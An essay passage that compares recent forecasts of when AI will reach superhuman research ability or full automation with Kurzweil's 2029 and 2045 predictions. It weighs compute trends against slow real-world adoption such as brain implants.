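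Recent forecasts vary widely, and many changed after METR's study. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on a "superhuman AI researcher". A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below half. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher.

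| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
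| Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Kurzweil's date, which once looked extremely early, is now later than several of these forecasts. The early forecasts aren't independent, though, since most of them rely on the same partly redacted study. They also change quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would cause as much speedup by November as the group's members now think it did. That is a reason to take the speedup seriously, but also to doubt that the revised model is precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2030.

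### What they imply for 2045

If an intelligence explosion happened in the late 2020s, machine superintelligence would arrive long before 2045. Even without an explosion, AI could improve a great deal by then. In recent years, a dollar has bought about 49 percent more computation each year, and algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. Together, those rates would increase the effective computation a dollar buys about a millionfold in nine years. But algorithms might improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing, and a millionfold gain in effective computation wouldn't make AI a million times more intelligent.

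Kurzweil also expects people to have connected their brains to computers by 2045, which takes more than good software. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Their view is compatible with Kurzweil being right about 2029, but it makes a transformed society in 2045 much less certain.

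Transformer recounts Narayanan and Kapoor's point that developers could let AlphaZero play millions of games in a few hours, but have spent decades on self-driving cars because each round of improvement has to be safe on real roads. Brain implants would also be slow to test, because they would need surgery, regulatory approval and years of observation in patients. A superhuman researcher could design better implants and run fewer failed trials, but it would still have to wait for the results. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date, developers will have only five years for that work before Kurzweil's deadline.
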